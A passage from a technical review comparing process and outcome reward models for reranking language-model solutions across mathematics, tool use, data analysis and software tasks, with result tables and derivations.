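To test the effect of label noise more directly, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the MMLU-Pro solutions, which replaced about 60 percent of the step labels. With 16 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, the PRM classifier's accuracy rose from 65.6 to 66.6 percent, about a point above the ORM classifier. With four candidates it did not improve. Label noise may therefore be hiding a small advantage for the PRM, and perhaps a larger one if Gemini's labels were still poor. But the PRM classifier remained more than three points behind the generative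 ORM, which used only outcome labels.

Step labels also hurt the generative PRM by leaving few long solutions in its training data. Generative verifiers are trained on written checks whose verdicts match the labels. A generative ORM's check has to match one label, but a generative PRM's check has to match every step label up to the first mistake. If each verdict independently matches its label 95 percent of the time, all of them match on 60 percent of ten-step solutions and only 8 percent of fifty-step ones. In MMLU-Pro, 28 percent of solutions passed this filter for the generative PRM, compared with 51 percent for the generative ORM.

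The generative PRM gained least over a majority vote in the subjects where its training solutions differed most in length from the test solutions. But when Lee and colleagues relaxed the filter, so that a check had to agree only on whether the solution contained a mistake, the filter kept 46 percent of solutions and accuracy with 16 candidates rose by only 0.6 points. The relaxed filter removed only about a third of the length mismatch, so the test doesn't show how much a full correction would help.

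### Tool use and the choice of rule

The strongest result for a PRM outside mathematics comes from *ToolComp*, a set of 485 questions that a model answers by calling tools such as a search engine, a calculator and Python. Each step consists of a thought, a tool call and the tool's output. GPT-4o labeled the steps used for training. When choosing among 30 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the PRM reached 42.7 percent accuracy and the ORM 23.9 percent. After the generator was trained further, the PRM reached 60.3 percent, about 11 points above the ORM.

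These leads depend entirely on how the PRM's step scores become one score. On attempts by the further-trained generator, the results were:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 60.3% |
| Average | 25.7% |
| Minimum | 23.7% |
| Product | 23.1% |

The PRM would have lost badly to the ORM under any rule but the maximum. *ToolComp* explains that the minimum and the average punish an attempt for a wrong step even if the model later recovers, while the product favours short attempts. The highest-scoring step tends to come late, when there is more evidence of whether the attempt worked. This result supports the self-correction explanation more strongly than any of the MMLU-Pro results do, because changing only how the scorer treats early mistakes turned a large loss into a large win. The paper chose the rule using the same questions it reports results on, which favours the PRM, but a gap of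 more than 30 points is too large for that choice to explain.

*ToolComp* also tested whether denser labels are better. A PRM that scored each whole step reached 60.3 percent, but one that scored the thought, the choice of tool and the tool's input separately reached 49.5 percent, about the same as the ORM. The paper suggests that the finer labels may be noisier or too restrictive. Leaving the tool's output out of each step also lowered the whole-step PRM's accuracy, to 55.4 percent.

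### Does training on mathematics transfer?

Developers have far more step labels for mathematics than for other subjects, so they might hope to train a PRM on mathematics and use it elsewhere. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on mathematics, code and general conversation. They trained the PRM on Monte Carlo step labels for mathematics but only on final labels for the other tasks. With 64 candidates, the PRM beat the ORM on MATH-500 at every model size they tested.

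A 9-billion-parameter PRM did better than the ORM on programming problems from LiveCodeBench but worse on science questions from GPQA. For a 32-billion-parameter PRM, the reverse was true. Step labels for mathematics thus gave no reliable benefit on these tasks. Hou and colleagues conclude that developers should collect step labels for every task they care about, but the experiment did not test labels made for science or code.

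Transfer worked better on logic puzzles, which are closer to mathematics. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) built training examples with a known first mistake. A program generates a correct chain of deductions, inserts an error at one step and recomputes everything that follows from it. For most types of error, a symbolic prover then confirms that the altered step does not follow from the earlier ones. This method avoids most of the noise found in labels from a language model, but it needs problems with an explicit logical form.

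A PRM trained on 20,000 of these examples chose among eight solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B. It averaged 61.5 percent accuracy over seven reasoning tests, compared with 54.0 percent for a majority vote. A scorer adapted to mathematics reached 61.0 percent, so training on logic itself added only half a percentage point.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are less convincing. Chi and Wang report 59.1 percent for their PRM and 57.4 percent for the majority vote, but their seven separate results for the vote average 60.9 percent. On one test, the vote's accuracy is higher than the ceiling they give for any selector, which is impossible. At least one printed figure must be wrong, and the PRM may not beat the vote for this generator. Chi and Wang did not include an ORM, so neither set of results shows whether outcome labels would have done as well.

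### Data analysis, where mistakes can be useful

Agents that analyse data write code, run it and use the output to decide what to do next. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found two reasons why existing PRMs judge this work badly. An agent that has not yet seen a data file may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the right name. PRMs often gave such steps very low scores even when the agent later solved the task. They also missed silent errors, where the code runs without an error message but produces a wrong result, such as a map that lacks a region the agent says it has drawn.

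The paper's own model, DataPRM, can run code to check a step. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a mistake that the agent can correct and 0 to one that it can't recover from. The table shows DataPRM's accuracy on DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, when choosing among attempts by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Selection method | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
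| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen mathematics PRM, 7B | 29.6% | 26.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen mathematics PRM, 72B | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM, 32B | 32.7% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| DataPRM, 4B | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

Both mathematics PRMs did worse than a majority vote, and the smaller one lost accuracy with every increase in the number of candidates. DataPRM did better than either, with far fewer parameters. On the data-analysis tasks in ScienceAgentBench, its lead over the vote was similar, 25.6 to 23.1 percent, but that is a difference of only two of the 78 tasks.

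Qiu and colleagues removed parts of DataPRM to see what each contributed. With 16 candidates, a version that could not run code and gave only scores of 0 or 1 reached 38.9 percent on DABStep. Letting it run code raised this to 39.8 percent, and adding the middle score raised it to 40.9 percent. Treating recoverable mistakes more leniently helped, but much less than the choice of rule did in *ToolComp*.

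Qiu and colleagues tried three ways of filtering out doubtful training examples, and all three lowered accuracy with 16 candidates, to between 39.3 and 40.0 percent. They think the variety of the examples mattered more than their purity. The reranking comparison includes no ORM trained on the same attempts, so DataPRM's success is stronger evidence for the value of a scorer built for the task than for that of step labels.

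### Software agents

In software repair, outcome labels are easy to get because a program can run tests on the finished code. An attempt may include dozens of searches, edits and test runs, and labeling each step takes much more work. *AgentLens* (2026) notes that the main public collections of such attempts select or organize them mostly by outcome. Developers therefore have more suitable data for training an ORM than a PRM.

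Some scorers in this field carry the name "process reward model" without scoring steps. The one in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reads a finished attempt and rates it against a rubric, a list of criteria such as how well the agent located the fault and checked its repair. The total is

$$s = \sum_{k} w_k\, q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the rating on criterion $k$, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is its weight. Like an ORM, the model gives one score to a complete attempt, so it has no step scores to combine and no false alarms that pile up with length. Unlike an ORM, it learns from comparisons between attempts and from judgments based on the rubric.

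*SWE-TRACE* points out that a rubric score can separate two failed attempts if one came closer to finding the fault, or two successful ones if one was more disciplined. Neither distinction affects a reranker's accuracy when success means passing tests on the final code. The rubric then improves accuracy only if attempts with a better process are also more likely to produce a working repair.

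## Better rankings from outcome labels alone

If one label per solution teaches a scoring model too little, a model trained only on outcome labels should rerank poorly regardless of its design. Several methods test this prediction by keeping the outcome labels but changing the form of the score, how the model combines its judgments of the steps, or what it can read or write before it gives a score.

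### Step scores from the ratio of two language models

Yuan and colleagues open their paper with the claim about sparsity, but their own method is evidence against it. An ordinary ORM has an extra output layer that produces a number. Their "implicit" reward model instead computes its score from two language models, a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a copy $\pi_\theta$ that changes during training:

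$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that a model writes solution $y$, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training on outcome labels raises $r$ for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum over tokens. Stopping the sum after step $t$ gives a score for the unfinished solution:

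$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}.$$

The score for the step itself is the change, $q_t - q_{t-1}$. Yuan and colleagues prove that $q_t$ is a kind of average of the scores of all the finished solutions that could follow:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\le t}\right].$$

The proof is short. The term $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is just $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which splits into the ratio for the opening times the ratio for the rest of the solution, $z$. The ratio for the opening is the same for every continuation. If the reference model writes the continuations, the average of the other ratio is

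$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})} = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid y_{\le t}) = 1.$$

Only the ratio for the opening remains, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$.

Suppose both models are equally likely to start the dairy solution with 68 + 82 = 150. The reference model then adds this morning's milk 30 percent of the time, and the trained model does so 60 percent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, a step that adds the milk scores $\ln(0.6/0.3)$, or 0.69, and a step that leaves it out scores $\ln(0.4/0.7)$, or −0.56. The probabilities shifted without anyone labeling either step, because solutions that included the milk had the right answer more often.

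The equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it guarantees only that the step scores agree with the model's own scores for whole solutions, not that they are accurate. The average also gives more weight to the best continuations when $\beta$ is small. If 30 percent of continuations scored 1 and the rest 0, the ordinary mean would be 0.30, but the formula gives 0.94 with the $\beta$ of 0.05 used in the experiments.

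Yuan and colleagues trained implicit models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They tested these models on MATH-500 with the same generators and candidate counts as for the six released reward models. They also trained a PRM on the same solutions with Monte Carlo step labels, following *Math-Shepherd*. The table shows accuracy averaged over 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

| Scoring model | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Overall |
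|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, preference loss (DPO) | 23.9 | 55.5 | 71.7 | 50.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy loss | 23.6 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 48.4 |
| Implicit, KTO loss | 17.5 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 45.7 |
| PRM with Monte Carlo labels | 22.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reward training | 16.5 | 50.5 | 70.5 | 45.8 |

The best implicit model beat the PRM by 2.6 points without any step labels. The choice of loss made a larger difference, since the KTO version, which learns from single solutions instead of pairs, scored slightly below an untrained language model that ranks solutions by their probability. Used alone, the cross-entropy and KTO versions did worse than a majority vote, but weighting the votes by their scores beat the plain vote.

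With the cross-entropy loss, one labeled solution per problem was enough to improve the accuracy of all three generators. Adding solutions per problem improved the implicit models more than adding problems did.

Yuan and colleagues trained their best model further on the Monte Carlo step labels, but it did not improve, and its average went from 50.4 to 50.1 percent. (These figures are averages of the individual results. The printed averages, 49.3 and 49.2, differ but also show no improvement.) They caution that the labels were noisy and that another training method might make better use of them. Monte Carlo labels are also made from outcomes, so they may have repeated much of what the model had already learned, and human labels might have added more.

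The experiment didn't include an ordinary ORM, so it doesn't show that the log-ratio form improves on one. A later test also didn't reproduce the lead over Monte Carlo labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trained an implicit model and a Monte Carlo PRM on another set of solutions, and the implicit model averaged 49.6 percent on MATH-500, compared with 53.8 percent for the PRM. That test used the cross-entropy loss, which had performed worse than the preference loss in the original experiments.

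### A solution as a bag of openings

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* attributes the implicit model's weakness to scoring a solution by the sum of its step scores, because training on a failed solution then pushes every step's score down equally. The paper's alternative, learnable credit assignment (LCA), treats a solution as wrong if any part of it is wrong.

This is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which one label covers a "bag" of items and is positive if at least one item is positive. Here the bag is a solution and the items are its openings: the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to the whole solution. An opening is positive if it contains a mistake. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability of a mistake in the first $t$ steps, the obvious score for the solution is the largest $p_t$, and training would fit that maximum to the outcome label.

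In preliminary experiments, this turned the model into an ordinary ORM. The last opening is the complete solution, so it contains every mistake in the shorter ones. A model can therefore fit all the labels by predicting zero for every shorter opening and predicting whether there is a mistake only for the complete solution. On wrong solutions, the model's predictions stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped. Its ability to find the first mistake improved early in training and then collapsed. Medical images, a common use of multiple-instance learning, do not have this problem, because no single region of a tissue slide contains all the others.

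LCA replaces the maximum with a weighted average:

$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Openings that look more likely to be wrong get more weight, but every opening gets some. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the average approaches the maximum. Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at step 3, and $\alpha = 1$:

| Predictions for the five openings | Maximum | Weighted average | Loss |
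|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The maximum is the same for all three rows, so it doesn't train the model to find the mistake before the end. With the weighted average, the second row has a much lower loss than the first. The third row's loss is lower still, but a model that flags correct opening steps incurs a higher loss whenever those steps appear in a correct solution. The paper's proof that LCA can recover the true labels depends on this penalty, and it assumes a limit on how much more often correct openings appear in wrong solutions than in right ones.

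The proof also requires a small $\alpha$, but a small value weakens the protection against collapse. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the weighted average for the first row is already 0.9998. The main experiments used $\alpha = 1$, which the researchers chose by testing values on the MATH part of ProcessBench. Human step labels therefore helped set $\alpha$, but were not used to train the model.

The training data were the *Math-Shepherd* solutions with their step labels removed. The table compares LCA with other scoring models on MATH-500. SCAN is a PRM trained on denoised Monte Carlo labels. The last column averages results for 8, 32 and 64 candidates.

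| Selection method | Mistral-7B, 64 candidates | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 candidates | Qwen2.5-7B, 64 candidates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.8 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 50.2 |
| Implicit model | 17.6 | 62.8 | 69.2 | 49.6 |
| PRM with Monte Carlo labels | 33.2 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 53.8 |
| SCAN | 33.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 54.2 |
| LCA | 35.4 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 55.2 |

LCA has the highest average, although it was trained only on outcome labels. With the strongest generator, it got just four more problems right out of 500 than the majority vote did. The scoring rule may also have lowered the results of the two Monte Carlo PRMs. The paper multiplied their step scores, but using only the last step's score usually works better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels.

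The comparison again lacks an ordinary ORM. The version that collapsed into an ordinary ORM could have been used here, but the paper tested it only on finding mistakes. That version might have reranked solutions about as well as LCA, so the results don't show that learning to locate mistakes improved the reranking.

LCA was fairly robust to false positives. When the researchers replaced 20 percent of the correct solutions in PRM800K with faulty ones labeled "correct", the model's score for finding the first mistake fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. On solutions to MMLU-Pro questions, it scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a model trained on every step label. The solution labels in that test came from the step labels, so they did not include lucky guesses.

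### Generative verifiers trained on their verdicts

Lee and colleagues compared rerankers across fourteen subjects and found that a generative verifier trained on outcome labels performed best. It can redo the arithmetic in writing, for example by adding 68, 82 and 50, before giving its verdict, whereas a classifier must judge a solution in a single pass.

One way to train such a verifier is reinforcement learning. The verifier writes a group of separate checks of the same solution, each ending in a verdict. A check earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

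$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Suppose the verifier checks candidate 4 in the dairy problem eight times and correctly marks it wrong in three of them. The average reward is 0.375, so those three checks have an advantage of 0.625 and the other five have −0.375. Training makes the text of the three successful checks more likely. Checks that account for the 24 unsold gallons will reach the right verdict more often, so the verifier learns to look for such omissions even though the label doesn't identify them. If all eight checks reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the verifier learns nothing from that solution.

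*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* calls its version of this method TIPS. The verifier writes a check of the solution, marks each step as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. Only the verdict affects the reward, so the step marks get no direct feedback, but they follow from the same written check as the verdict.

The ProcessBench F1 score combines a model's accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on correct ones. Training on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems raised the score from 60.3 to 85.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM trained with step labels scores 78.3.

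The researchers also trained an implicit reward model on the 4-billion-parameter Instruct version of Qwen3. It scored 26.7 with 3,200 labeled solutions and 41.5 with 197,000. With TIPS, the same model scored 77.7 after training on 3,200. Both methods used outcome labels, so sparse labels can't explain the difference.

The written check accounts for much of the gain from training. When the Instruct model had to output its marks and verdict without writing a check first, training raised its F1 score by only 0.7 points, and its verdicts became less accurate. With a written check, training raised its F1 score by 13.9 points and its verdict accuracy by 17.6 points.

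People who examined 60 of this model's checks found that it had located the first mistake correctly in 47 cases. In 38 of those, it also explained the mistake correctly.

A model can get better at recognising wrong solutions without getting better at finding where they go wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly during training, but its F1 score for marking steps peaked early and then declined.

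### Finding mistakes and choosing answers

TIPS also reranked eight solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each problem in five mathematics datasets. It excluded solutions that the verifier classified as wrong and chose the remaining solution with the highest average step score. The table compares average accuracy with the F1 scores from ProcessBench.

| Selection method | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
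|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 67.8% |
| Implicit model, 197,000 solutions | 41.5 | 68.8% |
| SCAN, Monte Carlo labels | 61.7 | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained as a verifier | 63.8 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 77.7 | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained as a verifier | 60.3 | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 85.2 | 73.3% |
| At least one correct (Pass@8) | – | 78.1% |

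A model can rerank fairly well and still be bad at locating mistakes. SCAN's F1 score for locating mistakes is 20 points higher than the implicit model's, but its reranking accuracy is only 0.4 points higher. The untrained Thinking model is slightly worse than SCAN at locating mistakes, but its reranking accuracy is 3.6 points higher. TIPS then raised the Thinking model's F1 score by 24.9 points and its reranking accuracy by only 0.5 points.

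A reranker doesn't have to locate mistakes or judge every candidate correctly, and several of the eight candidates may have the right answer.

Writing the checks takes a lot of computation. The Instruct model's checks averaged about 1,800 tokens at the end of training, so checking eight candidates would take nearly 15,000 tokens. TIPS adds little for the Thinking model, which already works as a reranker without special training.

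### Selecting or solving

A verifier that can check a hard solution may also be able to solve the problem. It could then work out its own answer and pick any candidate that matches. Its accuracy would mostly reflect how well it solves problems, and would be weak evidence of whether outcome labels are a good way to train a reranker. Reranking would also be less useful, since the verifier could answer the question directly.

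The best-of-8 results raise this suspicion. The candidates came from an older 7-billion-parameter model, while the untrained Thinking model correctly answers 80 percent of the 2026 AIME problems. The Thinking model also chose among the candidates nearly as well before TIPS as after.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* tests whether TIPS simply makes its models better solvers. The models attempted problems from two competitions, AIME and HMMT, before and after training. The researchers also trained a control model to solve problems rather than check solutions, rewarding it for correct final answers.

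| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | Finding the first mistake (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.4% | 63.8 |
| Same, trained to solve problems | 55.8% | 33.3% | 62.8 |
| Same, with TIPS | 53.3% | 31.8% | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.0% | 53.0% | 60.3 |
| Same, with TIPS | 80.8% | 54.6% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 86.7% | 74.2% | 80.3 |

TIPS made the models much better at finding mistakes but had little effect on how well they solved problems. The control model did not improve at finding mistakes. The 30-billion-parameter model solves problems much better than the 4-billion-parameter model with TIPS, but it has a lower F1 score.

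This is good evidence that training on verdicts teaches a separate skill. It doesn't establish how the verifier reranks, because the test measures how well it finds mistakes, and it had most of its reranking accuracy before training. A more direct test would have the verifier answer the same problems, then measure how well it chooses among candidates on the ones it got wrong. The paper doesn't report such a test.

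The implicit models show a clearer separation between choosing solutions and writing them. When Yuan and colleagues had theirs solve MATH-500 directly, the best reranker, trained with the preference loss, solved only 25.8 percent of the problems, down from 45.2 percent before training. Yet when it chose among 64 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, 57.0 percent of its choices were correct. Training may have damaged its ability to write solutions without removing its knowledge of the problems, but it plainly wasn't choosing by writing out a good solution of its own.

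Building the scorer from the generator itself also avoids the objection, because any improvement in the choice of solution then can't come from a stronger solver.

### Scoring candidates together

Most reward models score each candidate separately, so they can't use the agreement among candidates that makes majority voting work. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) use only outcome labels to train a small network that processes all the candidates' answers before scoring any of them. Its input is the generator's internal representation of each answer and the share of candidates that agree with that answer.

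The network has a single transformer layer, the basic building block of a language model, so it is far too small to solve competition problems by itself. The layer can compare an answer with all the others or only with equivalent ones. This lets the network learn how much weight to give agreement among answers, whereas a vote always relies on it. In the dairy example, where the most common answer is wrong, a high score for the reasoning behind $616 could outweigh the four votes for $441.

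With 64 candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the network chose a correct answer for 58.7 percent of problems from the AMC 12 competition. The best of the other methods, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, reached 55.2 percent. The PRM had not trained on this generator's solutions, which may partly explain its lower score. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a version of their network that saw only one candidate at a time, with the same design and the same kind of labels. It did worse, so the other candidates supply useful information. The gains were clear only with 16 or more candidates.

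The network also does more than count votes. On the Omni-MATH problems, Kim and colleagues used random decisions in place of the program that decides whether two answers are equivalent, and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell only from 34.8 to 33.6 percent, while the accuracy of weighted voting with scores from a simpler single-candidate model fell from 32.1 to 24.6 percent.

The method needs the generator's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide. But it scored 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, while a language model that reads the solutions and picks one took about 130 seconds.

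### Scoring the reasoning given the answer

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, turns the usual task around. A generator writes reasoning and then an answer. The inverse model, a fine-tuned copy of the generator, sees the problem and the answer first and estimates how likely the reasoning is. The candidate's score is the average log-probability per token of its reasoning, $C$, given the problem, $P$, and its own answer, $A$:

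$$\frac{1}{|C|+1}\,\log q(C \mid P, A).$$

The extra token in the denominator marks the end of the reasoning. The model doesn't need an answer key at test time because it uses the answer in the candidate solution.

Training on correct solutions alone did not work well, because the model tended to ignore the answer. Korman therefore added a term that compares correct and wrong solutions to the same problem:

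$$\max\big(0,\; m - (\ell_+ - \ell_-)\big).$$

Here $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the average log-probabilities for the correct and the wrong solutions. The term penalises the model unless $\ell_+$ exceeds $\ell_-$ by at least the margin $m$. Without it, a solution that leaves out this morning's milk could score well, because its reasoning is consistent with its answer of $441. The term uses outcome labels to train the model to score such reasoning lower.

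Korman tested the method with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target. The table covers only problems where the 32 candidates included both correct and wrong answers, since which candidate is chosen makes no difference on the others.

| Selection method | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
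| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |

The inverse model did far better than the vote on Countdown. On GSM8K it was ahead by about five problems out of 472, a difference that could be due to chance. It helped most when correct answers were in the minority. On those GSM8K problems, it succeeded 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 19.3 percent for the vote. When correct answers were in the majority, the vote did better, with 99.7 percent compared with 92.7 percent for the inverse model.

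Countdown is an unusually favourable test. The answer is a full arithmetic expression, so it reveals most of the solution, and a short program could check it without a reward model. Picking the shortest reasoning also works well there, which suggests that wrong solutions often show superficial signs of being wrong. The GSM8K results are more relevant to ordinary reranking, but neither test includes a standard ORM trained on the same solutions.

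### Adding some step labels to many outcome labels

Developers don't have to choose one kind of label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trains a single model on a small set of step labels and a larger set of outcome labels. At each step, the model predicts the chance $a_t$ that the step breaks a valid solution and the chance $b_t$ that it repairs an invalid one. If $g_t$ is the chance that the solution is valid after step $t$, then

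$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-a_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,b_t, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

Step labels train $g_t$ wherever available, and an outcome label trains the final value, $g_T$. Because $g_T$ depends on all the earlier predictions, the outcome label also adjusts them.

If repair is impossible, $g_T$ is the product of each step's chance of doing no damage, as in conditional reward modeling. Allowing repair raises the scores of solutions that correct earlier mistakes. Suppose $g$ has dropped to 0.38 after a doubtful step, and the next step has a 5 percent chance of breaking a valid solution and an 80 percent chance of repairing an invalid one. The score rises to 0.86, whereas without repair it would fall to 0.36.

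The researchers trained the model on a fifth of PRM800K and on outcome-labeled solutions from *AceMath*, at a ratio of one to three. They also trained versions on each kind of label alone. The reranking figures are averages over six generators and 8 to 128 candidates per problem on MATH-500.

| Training labels | Reranking accuracy | Beam search accuracy | Finding the first mistake (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
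| Step labels only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |

For reranking, outcome labels alone did almost as well as outcome and step labels together. Adding step labels clearly helped the model find mistakes and improved beam search, where the model must score unfinished solutions.

Simpler models on the same base gave a similar result. One trained on outcome labels copied to every step, as in the token-level ORM, averaged 73.9 percent in reranking, while an ordinary PRM trained on the step labels averaged 69.1 percent. The gap was largest on solutions from a DeepSeek model that writes long reasoning. There, the outcome-trained model chose correct solutions 62.4 percent of the time and the PRM 46.0 percent, which was worse than the 51.6 percent accuracy of a single attempt. PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake, which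 may have left the PRM unable to judge solutions that recover from one.

These comparisons reflect the data a developer might realistically collect, in which outcome labels outnumber step labels and cover more varied solutions. They don't isolate the effect of label density, because the outcome-labeled and step-labeled solutions came from different generators. An AI judge had also removed doubtful cases from the outcome-labeled solutions, so their labels were cleaner than those from an answer check alone.
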